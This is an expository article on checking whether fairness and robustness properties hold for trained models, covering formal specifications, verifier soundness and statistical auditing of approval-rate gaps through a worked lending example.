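# How to tell whether a fairness or robustness property really holds for a trained model

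## What it means for a trained model to have a property

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a large set of numbers to examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. Lenders use such models to decide on loan applications, and carmakers use them to recognise road signs. People who build, buy or regulate these models often want to know whether they are fair (roughly, that they do not treat some group of people worse without good reason) and robust (roughly, that small or irrelevant changes to an input do not disrupt the output). Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, cites failures of both kinds, with corporate recruiting tools that are biased against women and a classifier that no longer recognises a stop sign once somebody has added graffiti.

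"Fair" and "robust" are too vague to test. Someone first has to replace them with a property, which is a statement about the model's behaviour that can be true or false, such as "the approval rates of two groups differ by at most 0.10". The property's specification is the exact formula, including the inputs or population it covers. The intended property is what people wanted from the system when they wrote the formula. A developer who reports that a model "is fair" has usually checked a specification, and needs a further argument to show that the intended property holds.

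### Data, model and property

Ordinary program verification, in Wing's account, tries to establish

M ⊨ P

where M is a program or an abstract model of one, P is a property in some discrete logic, and ⊨ means "satisfies". M might be a program whose processes share data under locks, and P might be "never deadlocks", i.e. the processes never end up all waiting for one another. A proof covers every run of the program at once, which spares engineers the hopeless job of testing the runs one by one. If the program interacts with its surroundings, they add a description E of the environment and prove E, M ⊨ P. For a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system.

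For a trained model Wing proposes a different formula:

D, M ⊨ P

D stands for data, both the available data, on which developers train and test the model, and the unseen data, on which the model has to work later. Ordinary verification has no such term because a program such as a sorting routine is correct or incorrect regardless of which lists people give it. Fairness needs one because the difference between two groups' approval rates depends on who applies, so the same model can have a small gap in one city and a large gap in another.

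P changes too. "Never deadlocks" is either true or false of a system with discrete states, but robustness formulas range over continuous quantities such as pixel brightness, and fairness formulas usually contain probabilities. The logic behind ⊨ therefore has to change as well, and the notes on a June 2025 lecture by Wing (2025), also titled *Trustworthy AI*, list interval analysis and probabilistic logics as candidates. M is also hard for people to understand by reading it, because a machine produced it and nobody would have written it that way.

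A similar division appears in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which builds its guarantees from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model serves the same purpose as D, but also describes how the world changes. In both schemes, a guarantee is relative to a description that somebody supplied. Some things that people want may be impossible to express as a formula. Wing names transparency and ethics as possible cases, and concludes that verification will be limited to what can be formalised. The later version of *Trustworthy AI* in *Communications of the ACM* adds that laws, policies and social norms might provide a context in which a formalisable question can arise.

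### The basic formulas

Take an invented lender whose model approves or refuses loan applications. The lender runs the model on 1,000 test applicants, with this result:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 480 | 0.60 |
| B | 200 | 104 | 0.52 |

Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval and G for the applicant's group. The statistical parity difference, in the form that the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) gives, is

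Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

and here it comes to 0.60 − 0.52 = 0.08. The order of subtraction is a convention. The software toolkit *AI Fairness 360* (2018) subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, so with B as the unprivileged group it would return −0.08. The lender's specification had better use the absolute value: the gap, in either direction, is at most 0.10.

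Equalised odds brings in what happened afterwards. Let Y = 1 mean that the applicant would repay. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, require

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 1 the formula equates the true positive rates (the share of good payers who get a loan), and for y = 0 the false positive rates (the share of defaulters who get one). The lender's table has no repayment column, so nobody can compute equalised odds from it, and a small parity gap does not show that equalised odds holds. Suppose that 500 applicants in A and 100 in B would repay, and that the 480 approvals in A went to 450 good payers and 30 defaulters, and the 104 approvals in B to 60 good payers and 44 defaulters. Then a good payer has a 90% chance of a loan in A and a 60% chance in B, while the parity gap is still 0.08.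 Conversely, a model that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy equalised odds but violate exact parity whenever the groups repay at different rates.

Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. In the version that Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, introduced, the model may decide partly at random, so M(x) is a distribution over outcomes for person x, and for every two people x and y

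dist(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

The right-hand side measures how different the two people are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1. The left-hand side measures how different their prospects are, which for a yes-or-no decision can be the difference between their chances of approval. Two applicants at distance 0.05 may have approval chances of 0.60 and 0.64, but not 0.60 and 0.70. The condition depends on the choice of d, and Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to such a measure is among the hardest parts of their framework. They imagine that a regulator could impose it or a civil rights organisation could propose it.

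*Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) avoids most of that difficulty with a much simpler test. Software is causally fair with respect to a characteristic if changing only that characteristic never changes the output. This amounts to setting d to zero for two applicants who differ only in group, and placing no constraint on other pairs.

Local robustness has nearly the same build. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define it at a given input x₀ as

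for every x: if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then M(x) = M(x₀)

Here M(x) is a label such as "stop sign", the double bars stand for a chosen distance, and the radius ε (sometimes written δ) is the largest change that the specification allows. This definition resembles individual fairness because both require invariance. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) treats fairness and robustness alike in this way, meaning that the model's behaviour stays stable under a stated set of admissible changes. The property is undefined unless that set is stated.

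### Four readings of "holds"

Suppose somebody reports that one of these properties holds. There are at least four things this could mean.

Saying that a model has a fairness or robustness property could mean that the property holds on a particular test set. With the data and the model's outputs, we can settle this by counting.

It could hold on average over a population, most of whose members nobody has tested. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, put this reading in a general form. A requirement consists of a precondition on the input, a postcondition on the output and a distribution over inputs that represents the place of use, and the model passes if

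Pr(postcondition | precondition) ≥ k

for a chosen threshold k. Exceptions can exist, provided they are rare enough under that distribution. This suits a camera that meets random noise better than one that meets an attacker, since an attacker will go looking for the exceptions.

A property could hold for every input near a given one, which is how local robustness works. This definition doesn't involve a distribution of inputs, and a single exception inside the radius makes the property false. But the property is defined around one point x₀, and Katz and colleagues warn that it may not carry over to points that nobody checked. Whether it holds can also depend on the numbers in the formula. They tested a variant that limits how far the network's confidence in each label may move, using a network for aircraft collision avoidance. At one of their five input points, the property was false with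 limits of 0.01 and 0.02 but true with a limit of 0.03.

The property could also hold for every possible input. In a continuous input space, only a model that gives everything the same label can keep its label unchanged within ε of every point. Any other classifier has a boundary between two labels, and points on either side of it can be arbitrarily close. Katz and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring that any two nearby inputs in a region have similar confidences instead of identical labels. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) adds an extra label for "cannot certify this point" and requires only that no two points within ε of each other get different ordinary labels. A model could satisfy that by giving every point the extra label, so the result is useful only alongside a figure for accuracy.

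People sometimes want a property to hold only for the inputs a model is likely to receive, rather than for every possible input. Galhotra and colleagues point out that a bank may care about discrimination only among applications like those of its own customers. Restricting the test to those applications can hide discrimination that exists elsewhere, and it can also produce a disparity. If older customers have higher incomes and larger savings, software that looks only at income and savings will lend to more of them, although changing an applicant's age alone never changes the decision. Average lending rates can therefore differ between age groups even when a fairness property holds for every possible input, because the property and the comparison of averages are different formulas. Wing describes the same choice in terms of logic. Classical properties begin with "for all", but a model needs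 to be fair only on the distributions of data it will meet in use, and it is hard to specify which those are.

### What the lender's check establishes

The gap among the 1,000 test applicants is 0.08, so the claim "the gap is at most 0.10" is true of them, and no further evidence could change that.

The sample doesn't settle whether the property holds for the population the applicants came from. Group B has only 200 members in the sample, so reversing a handful of decisions would noticeably change its rate. The usual 95% confidence interval for the gap extends to about 0.16.

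The table doesn't show what would happen if an applicant's group changed, because two lenders that differ on this can produce the same table. One lender might apply the same credit threshold to everyone, with 60% of A and 52% of B meeting it. Changing an applicant's group would then have no effect on the decision. Another lender might use a threshold that exactly 52% of each group meets (416 people in A, 104 in B), with a model that also approves 64 applicants from A who fell just short. Each of those 64 would lose the loan if their group were changed to B.

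Hardt and colleagues proved that, for a class of tests, more applicants would not help. They constructed two situations. In one, the best available score for predicting repayment is the sum of the person's group, coded as +1 or −1, and a feature such as financial activity, so switching groups with everything else fixed changes the score by 2. In the other, the best score is the person's wealth, and the group plays no direct part. They chose the probabilities so that group, outcome and score have the same joint distribution in both situations. Any test that uses only those three quantities must therefore give the same result for both scores, even with unlimited data.

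Access to the model helps. Galhotra and colleagues observe that software permits an experiment that is rarely possible with people. A tester can run the program on an application, change the applicant's race, run it again and compare the results. This shows whether the change in race affects the result for that pair of applications. However, a model could pass this test on every pair and still rely on a proxy for race, such as the language an applicant speaks at home.

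The table also doesn't prove that the lender is fair. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that deliberately picks unqualified members of a minority to justify rejecting the group later. Such a lender could give its 104 loans in group B to the applicants least likely to repay, keep the gap at 0.08, and cite the defaults next year as a reason to refuse the whole group.

### Counterexamples and verifiers

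A counterexample is an input, or a pair of inputs, on which the model breaks the specification. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) gives a minimal example. Let f(x) = x, and let the property be that f(x) ≥ 1 whenever x is within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 is within that range, but f(0.99) = 0.99, which is less than 1, so the property is false. For local robustness, a counterexample is an input within the radius that gets a different label. For causal fairness, it is a pair of applications that differ only in group and get different decisions.

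The parity gap is a difference between rates, so one applicant's refusal cannot refute a claim about it. Wing leaves open what the equivalent of a counterexample should be for a trained model. When a property does cover every input in some set, a test can refute it by finding a counterexample, but no finite number of passed tests can prove it (Sifakis, 2026, *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*).

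A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a specification holds for every input in a region. It is sound if it never reports that a false property holds, and complete if it reports that every true property holds. Neither property alone makes a verifier useful, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "holds" is complete.

Practical verifiers often sacrifice completeness for speed by computing only a rough outer bound on the outputs. With f(x) = x again and inputs from 0.9 to 1.1, the output always exceeds 0.85, but a verifier that has only established that the output lies between 0.8 and 1.2 cannot confirm this. If it then answers "violated", papers differ on how to classify the mistake. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) counts a false "violated" against completeness. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural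 Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) counts it against soundness, because it defines a sound verifier as one that produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples. Readers comparing tools need to know which definition is being used, but under both, a property holds whenever a sound verifier answers "holds", which is the guarantee that matters most for safety.

The scoring rule in the annual competition for these tools reflects the same priority. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. When tools disagreed, the organisers required the tool that claimed a violation to produce a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network once.

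### From a passed check to the intended property

The step from "the check passed" to "the system has the property we wanted" is an inference, and it needs four premises:

1. The evidence supports the formula.
2. The running program matches the model that somebody analysed.
3. The inputs and the model in use match those in the test.
4. The formula expresses the intended property.

In D, M ⊨ P, the evidence corresponds fairly well to ⊨, the running program to M, the inputs in use to D, and the formula's meaning to P. Strength in one of these does not make up for weakness in another. For example, a flawless proof of the wrong formula does not show that the intended property holds.

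The lender's check fails on the first premise if it is read as a claim about the population. A sound verifier can establish that premise for the region it covers, but the second remains in question because verifiers mostly assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) exploits the difference between a full-precision network and its deployed form, with constructions that mislead every sound verifier its authors know of. Rounding also complicates verification competitions. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier editions of one competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's constraints by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both could in principle count as correct.

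The third premise can fail even if the formula and the proof stay the same. The lender might advertise in a new region, so that the 1,000 test applicants no longer represent the people applying. It might also retrain the model on fresh data, in which case the test was run on a model that no longer makes the decisions.

As for the fourth, Wing gives an example of a formula that is right for one job and wrong for another. A model that picks out cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but a model that inspects cars at the end of a production line should not. Fairness allows more mismatches of this kind because a lender must decide which notion of fairness applies, to whom and in what circumstances, as Sifakis stresses. Social scientists discuss this problem as one of construct validity, the degree to which a measurement captures what it is supposed to measure.

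Sifakis is more critical of verification than Wing. He grants that researchers can establish local robustness for particular networks, but holds that such results provide no basis for verifying the behaviour that matters in a whole system such as a car. He objects to the later premises but does not dispute the proofs themselves. Wing lists the same gap among her open problems, asking how to "lift" a property of one component to the system around it.

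Wing also asks a question that comes before any proof: "How can we trust the specification of D?" Describing unseen data requires assumptions, and they may well be the same ones used to build the model. Suppose a lender trains a model on last year's applicants, expecting next year's to resemble them. If the lender then specifies D as "applicants like last year's", it tests the model against that same expectation. Wing notes that classical verification has a similar problem, because engineers have to assume that E and P are correct and sometimes revise them along the way.

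Wing suggests two ways out of the circle. The first is to check D separately, with statistical tools such as sensitivity analysis, predictive checking and the study of residuals (the differences between a statistical model's predictions and the observed values). The lender could fit a description of applicants to the first half of the year and see how well it predicts the second half. The second is to start with a D small or simple enough for a person to check by inspection, then refine it in rounds, changing D, M or P as failures appear. Wing borrows this from a technique in formal methods that starts with a coarse model of a program and adds detail whenever a supposed counterexample turns out to exist only because the model was too coarse.

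Both methods are sensible, but neither is quite sufficient. Statistical checks can compare D only with data that have already arrived. Inspection works well for a ball of radius ε around an image, which can be defined in one line, but badly for "everyone who will apply next year", which nobody can specify in full. Robustness proofs therefore tend to use a D that is clearly defined but possibly too narrow, while fairness measurements tend to use one that is about as wide as people want but never fully specified.

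## Testing group fairness on a sample

A confidence interval indicates how far the lender's measured gap of 0.08 may be from the gap in the population. It is a range computed from the sample. If the sampling were repeated many times and a range computed the same way each time, a stated share of those ranges, usually 95%, would contain the true gap.

### An interval for the gap

Suppose the lender drew the applicants independently and at random from each group, and had fixed the model before looking at them. Write p_A and p_B for the true approval rates. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the outcome for one applicant from A has variance p_A(1 − p_A), and the average over n_A applicants has variance p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A. The two samples are independent, so their variances add up, and the square root of the sum is the standard error of the gap:

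SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

Nobody knows the true rates, but in a large sample the observed ones can stand in for them:

SE ≈ √[ 0.60 × 0.40/800 + 0.52 × 0.48/200 ] = √[ 0.000300 + 0.001248 ] ≈ 0.039

In large samples the measured gap is also approximately normal, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap about 95% of the time. The 95% interval, called a Wald interval, is therefore 0.08 ± 0.077, or about 0.003 to 0.157. Group B makes up a fifth of the applicants but contributes about 80% of the measured gap's variance, so adding applicants from group A would hardly narrow the interval.

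Zero lies just outside the interval, so the lender can reject exact parity at the usual 5% level. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the true gap were zero, is 0.042. One more approval in group B would have brought zero inside the interval. The tolerance of 0.10 lies well within the interval, so we can't tell from the data whether the true gap is at most 0.10. These results apply to the population the lender actually sampled, which may differ from the one it meant to sample, as Singh, Xia and colleagues warn in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023).

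Hoeffding's inequality avoids the Wald interval's two approximations, the normal shape and the plugged-in variance. For any number n of independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average differs from the true mean by t or more is at most 2 exp(−2nt²). If each group is allowed a 2.5% chance of such an error, solving for t gives margins of 0.052 for A and 0.105 for B. When both averages are within their margins, the estimated gap is off by at most the sum, 0.157. The resulting interval runs from −0.077 to 0.237, which rules out very little. Applying the inequality directly to the difference between the averages gives a smaller margin of 0.107, but the lender would still need about twice as many applicants to match the width of the Wald interval.

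Auditors can also get a standard error wrong by mistaking where the randomness comes from. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, examined the usual audit of insurance prices, a regression of price on a protected attribute and legitimate rating factors. The textbook formula treats the variation that the regression doesn't explain as random noise. But a pricing algorithm usually returns the same price for the same profile, so the unexplained variation is the error from fitting a linear model to a nonlinear pricing rule. On quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, the corrected formula changed standard errors by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction. The correction mattered even more in a test for proxy discrimination, where a rating factor stands in for the protected attribute. The usual formula flagged no insurers, but with the corrected one the effect was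 significant for all 34 and also exceeded the threshold for a substantial effect for 16 of them. Huang and Hooker had data on zip codes rather than individuals, and they present the numbers as an illustration rather than an audit of any company. The Wald interval for the lender avoids this problem because its only source of randomness is the draw of applicants.

### Showing that a gap is small

Even if the lender's interval had included zero, that would not have shown that the model satisfies parity. A wide enough interval includes zero whatever the true gap is, so a lender could pass by testing very few people. Huang and Hooker make the same point about audits in general, arguing that failing to reject fairness means only that the data contain too little evidence of a violation. They also warn that with a large enough sample, any non-zero gap becomes statistically significant, even one well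 within the accepted limits.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring the lender to reject the null hypothesis that the gap is 0.10 or more in either direction. The standard version is two one-sided tests (TOST), one against a gap of +0.10 or more and one against a gap of −0.10 or less, each at the 5% level. Passing both means the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. Schuirmann introduced the method in 1987 for drug regulation, where a manufacturer must show that two products are equivalent, not just that no one has detected a difference. Huang and Hooker apply it to pricing, with the burden of proof on the firm.

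The lender's 90% interval runs from 0.015 to 0.145, so it fails the equivalence test. If the measured gap stayed at 0.08 and the groups kept their proportions, the lender would need about 10,500 applicants to pass.

It is also possible to test for a violation of the tolerance. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, take as their null hypothesis that the gap in a chosen direction is no larger than the tolerance, and declare a violation only if a lower confidence bound for the gap exceeds it. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) does the same for a band on both sides of zero. Here a failure to reject again proves nothing, except that this time the firm benefits from the doubt. The same 1,000 applicants therefore give three different results, depending on the claim:

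| Claim | Evidence required (5% level) | Lender's result |
|---|---|---|
| The gap is not zero | 95% interval excludes 0 | Shown: 0.003 to 0.157 |
| The gap exceeds 0.10 | One-sided 95% lower bound above 0.10 | Not shown: bound is 0.015 |
| The gap is below 0.10 in both directions | 90% interval inside −0.10 to 0.10 | Not shown: 0.015 to 0.145 |

Huang and Hooker's protocol would return "insufficient information", a verdict separate from "pass" and "fail". *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), a company's evaluation of its own software for approving medical treatments in advance, uses similar reasoning to compare a 95% interval for the difference in error rates with a band of ±5 percentage points. An interval wholly inside the band counts as equivalence, and one wholly outside counts as a meaningful disparity. Using a 95% interval instead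 of a 90% one makes equivalence somewhat harder to show.

Who should bear the burden of proof depends partly on which mistake is worse. Singh and colleagues suggest that outside auditors test for unfairness, whereas a firm's own auditors may prefer to swap the hypotheses and test for fairness. Tang and colleagues distinguish certifying a violation from screening for one. In certification, the probability of a false accusation reaches 5% only if the true gap equals the tolerance, and for smaller gaps it falls to zero as the sample grows. This suits a regulator about to impose a fine. For screening, which is meant to give early warning, they propose tests that raise more false alarms near the tolerance but miss fewer real violations.

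### Power and sample size

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. Singh and colleagues give a formula for the number of people needed:

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [ σ_A²/q + σ_B²/(1 − q) ] / (τ − tolerance)²

Here n is the total sample size for both groups, q is the share of the sample drawn from A, τ is the true gap that the test should detect, and σ² is the variance of one person's outcome, which is p(1 − p) for an approval rate p. The two z values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

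Suppose the true rates are 0.60 and 0.55, the tolerance is zero, and half the people come from each group. The formula gives 3,060 people, or about 1,530 per group. If the lender keeps its 80:20 split, it needs about 4,830 in total. With its actual 800 and 200 applicants, it would detect a five-percentage-point gap only about a quarter of the time, so if its test had found no gap, that would have been weak evidence that none existed.

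The best split is proportional to the groups' standard deviations. These are nearly equal here, so the lender should sample about as many people from B as from A, even though B is smaller. When the true gap is close to the tolerance, the required sample is large however it is split, because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the two. If the tolerance is 0.10 and the true rates are 0.60 and 0.48, the formula gives about 9,600 people per group. A lender with a few thousand customers may therefore be unable to certify a borderline violation.

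Testing equalised odds usually requires more data than testing parity, since only people who would repay count towards the true positive rate. For an income-prediction model trained on US census survey data, Singh and colleagues found that a test of true positive rates needed about 1.6 times as many people as a test of parity. A small sample can still be enough to detect a large gap. In the lender example's hypothetical repayment figures, the lender approves 90% of the 500 good payers in A and 60% of the 100 in B. The Wald interval for that gap runs from about 0.20 to 0.40, well above zero, assuming the repayment labels are correct.

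### When a group is very small

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, wanted a test that still works for intersectional groups, i.e. groups defined by several attributes at once, such as women over 65 of a particular race. These are often tiny. Their procedure compares one group with everybody else:

1. Count the favourable and unfavourable decisions inside the group, and the same outside it.
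2. If all four counts are at least 30, compute the Wald interval and its p-value.
3. Otherwise, start from a flat Dirichlet prior, a distribution that treats every way of dividing the population among the four cells as equally likely. Add the four counts to its parameters to get the posterior, draw many sets of cell probabilities from that, compute the gap for each, and keep the middle 95% of the results as a credible interval.
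4. Reject parity if the p-value is below 0.05 or, for a small group, if the credible interval excludes zero.

The lender's counts are 480, 320, 104 and 96, which are large enough for the Wald interval. But suppose ten of the 1,000 applicants are over 75, and the model approved three of them, compared with 581 of the other 990. The Wald interval for the gap would be −0.573 to −0.001, which excludes zero and so indicates a significant disadvantage for applicants over 75. The credible interval is about −0.48 to 0.02, which includes zero, so the procedure does not reject parity.

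The two disagree because the Wald formula estimates the variance from the observed rate, which can be badly wrong in a group of ten. If the model treats everyone in the group alike, the estimated variance for that group is zero. Ferrara and colleagues found an extreme case in Adult, a standard dataset of US census records. One subgroup had only two members in the test data, yet its Wald interval ran from −0.204 to −0.192, which is far too narrow for so few people. Repeatedly resampling the data (bootstrapping) gave the same interval. The flat prior gave −0.190 to 0.488. But the choice of prior matters a lot for such a small group. Four priors built from the training data moved the upper end to between 0.000 and 0.037, whereas for a group of 1,522 people they changed either end by less than 0.02.

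Even a well-behaved test cannot find a disparity in a group that is too small. If a model refuses half of the population, a group of ten needs at least nine refusals before its disadvantage is significant. If the model refuses 90% of the population, even a group that is refused entirely needs at least 35 members to reach significance. After n refusals out of n, the probability under the flat prior that the group's true refusal rate is below 0.9 is 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. This must be under 0.025, and it is 0.02503 with 34 members and 0.0225 with 35. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes groups below such a limit as being in a "no-power zone".

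To compare the procedure with a fixed threshold of ±0.10, Ferrara and colleagues trained a standard decision-tree classifier on 20 random splits of each dataset. On COMPAS, which contains records of criminal defendants, some small subgroups had gaps beyond 0.10 but intervals too wide to reject parity. For one of these subgroups, the fixed threshold indicated a violation in roughly half of the splits, while the test gave the same result in all 20. On Adult, the test detected a violation that the fixed threshold missed in a large subgroup, whose gap was statistically significant but stayed under 0.10. Using a cut-off of 30 had little effect on the total number of violations found on Adult across all subgroups and splits, which was 1,159 with a cut-off of 1 and 1,097 with a cut-off of 30. The total hardly changed for cut-offs between 10 and 1,000.

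These comparisons show where the two methods disagree, but not which is right, because nobody knows the true gaps. The test also has exact parity as its null hypothesis, so Huang and Hooker's objections apply to it. In the large Adult subgroup, it reported a violation that a regulator with a tolerance of 0.10 would accept. In small groups, it reports "no statistically significant violation" where "insufficient information" would be more accurate. For the ten applicants over 75, the posterior gives a roughly 87% probability that the disadvantage exceeds 0.10. The posterior seems more useful than the test result here, and an auditor could compare it directly with a tolerance.

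### The four-fifths rule and New York City's audits

Many organisations skip statistical analysis and compare the measured rates with a fixed threshold. The best-known threshold is the four-fifths rule, from the employee selection guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under it, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The lender's ratio is 0.52/0.60 = 0.87, so it would pass.

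The four-fifths rule sets a minimum ratio between selection rates, but Ferrara and colleagues express it as a maximum difference of 0.2, which is a weaker requirement. Selection rates of 0.10 and 0.05 meet it because they differ by only 0.05, but their ratio is 0.5, which is below the rule's minimum of 0.8. Any two rates that differ by more than 0.2 also have a ratio below 0.8, since no rate can exceed 1. *Statistical inference for individual fairness* (2021) keeps the ratio and uses its inverse, 1.25, as the tolerance of a statistical test. It also extends the rule to other measures, for example by requiring each group's accuracy to be at least four-fifths of the best group's.

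A ratio should be reported with an interval too. For the lender, the usual calculation on a logarithmic scale gives 0.750 to 1.002, so we can't tell from the sample whether the population ratio meets the rule. This interval just includes parity, while the interval for the difference just excluded it. Both intervals are approximations, so a conclusion that depends on which one is used is weakly supported.

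Without a confidence interval, the four-fifths rule is unreliable for small groups. Suppose a model approves half of each of two groups in the population, and an auditor samples 20 people from each. The ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher will fall below 0.8 in about 46% of such samples.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have the tools independently audited for bias. Under rules that the city's consumer and worker protection department adopted in 2023, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex category, each race or ethnicity category, and each combination of the two. For a tool that selects candidates, the ratio is the category's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any category. For a tool that scores candidates, it is the share of the category that scored above the median of the whole sample,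 divided by the highest such share of any category. The employer must publish the ratios, but the rules set no minimum for them.

The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data if the published summary justifies the omission and still gives the category's size and selection rate. A percentage is a strange criterion, because the precision of a rate depends on the number of people in the category. In an audit of 100,000 candidates, the auditor could drop a category of 1,900, which is plenty for a reliable estimate, but in an audit of 500 the auditor has to keep a category of ten. Keeping such a small category can also distort the other results, because if it has the highest selection rate, that rate becomes the denominator in every other category's ratio.

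### Testing many groups

An auditor who tests 20 groups at the 5% level, all of which the model treats alike, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Intersectional audits soon exceed 20 groups. The attributes that Ferrara and colleagues used for COMPAS define 36 combinations of race, age and sex, and their procedure tests each group at the same level. (Searching for the worst-treated subgroup among all possible ones raises further problems.)

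The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. This limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it makes real disparities hard to detect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and flags the first k groups.

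Say the lender tests for a gap in five separate branches and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.042 and 0.30. Bonferroni's limit is 0.01, so it flags only the first branch. The Benjamini–Hochberg limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so that procedure flags the first three. It does not flag the fourth, which has the same p-value as the lender's original test and would have counted as significant on its own. Tang and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the share of false flags when an auditor combines it with their test for tolerance violations on groups that do not overlap. Their result holds in large samples and under certain regularity conditions.

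Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. To claim that every gap is within the tolerance, the lender has to pass all the tests, and if even one true gap is too large, the chance of passing the test for that gap is at most 5%. But one small group with a wide interval is enough to block the claim.

### Choosing a model with the test data

The intervals so far assume that the lender fixed the model before looking at the test data. In practice, developers train many versions and keep one that did well. Suppose the lender trains 20 models, each with a true gap of 0.12, and measures all of them on samples like its own. If the sampling errors were independent, the smallest measured gap would typically be about 0.05. Gaps measured on the same applicants tend to be off in the same direction, which lessens the effect, but a Wald interval around the selected model's gap is still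 too optimistic.

If the lender has a fixed list of models, it can divide the permitted error among them. The better of the two Hoeffding margins then widens from 0.107 to 0.145 for 20 models and to 0.182 for 1,000. The margin grows slowly with the number of models, but training usually searches an infinite set, so no such list exists.

PAC-Bayesian bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") can deal with an infinite set. The developer chooses a prior distribution π over models before seeing the data, and training produces a posterior distribution ρ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π) measures how far training has moved from the prior. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, generalise an earlier bound by Oneto and others, under which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

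true gap ≤ measured gap + √[ (KL + ln(4√n_A/δ)) / 2n_A ] + √[ (KL + ln(4√n_B/δ)) / 2n_B ]

for every posterior at once, with both gaps taken as absolute values. The developer can therefore choose ρ after seeing the data, and can even use the training data to compute the bound. The price is a wider margin. With 800 and 200 people and δ = 0.05, the two square roots add up to 0.20 if training hasn't moved at all, and to 0.26 if KL is 5. Bastian and colleagues derive a tighter version, and train models to minimise a combination of the bounds on error and unfairness.

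The formula above applies to a classifier that picks a model at random from ρ for each decision. This randomness can conceal a serious disparity. For example, if one model approves everyone in A and nobody in B, and another does the reverse, tossing a coin between them for each applicant gives everybody a 50% chance of approval and a gap of zero. But if the lender installs just one of the models, the gap is 1. For this reason, Bastian and colleagues also prove a bound for a single fixed classifier, a weighted majority vote of simple rules.

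This second bound is more useful on some datasets than on others. For parity between men and women on Adult, the bound was 5.3 percentage points on average, and the gap on test data was 3.8 points. On COMPAS, the bound was 24.2 points and the gap was 14.9. On a survey of medical expenditure with 41 features, the bound was 39.8 points and the gap was 4.5. A lender with a tolerance of ten points could have relied on the bound for Adult but not on the one for the medical survey, although the measured gap on the survey was almost as small.

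Setting aside some data for a single test is simpler. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a test into training. Its method learns a representation, a recoded version of each person's data that other developers can use for their own prediction tasks. It aims to keep the parity gap of any model built on the representation below a chosen ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. The method uses one part of the data to train a candidate representation and an adversary that tries to recover the protected attribute from it. The adversary is meant to produce the largest gap that any later model could have. The method then runs the adversary on the other part of the data and computes an upper confidence bound for its gap. If the bound is at most ε, the method returns the representation. Otherwise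 it returns "No Solution Found" and doesn't try a second candidate on the same data, because that would be another case of multiple comparisons.

Luo and colleagues ran this method and six others 20 times on each of three datasets, with δ = 0.1. Their method kept the gap within ε in at least 90% of runs and returned a solution in at least 90%. Four of the other methods met the limit on the validation data used to tune them but often exceeded it on test data for the same task. Twenty runs are too few to check a 10% failure rate precisely, since a method that never failed in 20 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%. The guarantee also assumes the best possible adversary, but the experiments used a trained model that only approximates it, so a stronger adversary might find a larger gap in a representation that passed.

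## What a failed search for counterexamples shows

If a property is supposed to hold for every input in a set, one counterexample refutes it, no matter how the tester found that counterexample. A failed search supports the property only if the search method would probably have found a violation had one existed. The probability of finding a violation is the power of the test, which is usually unknown for these searches.

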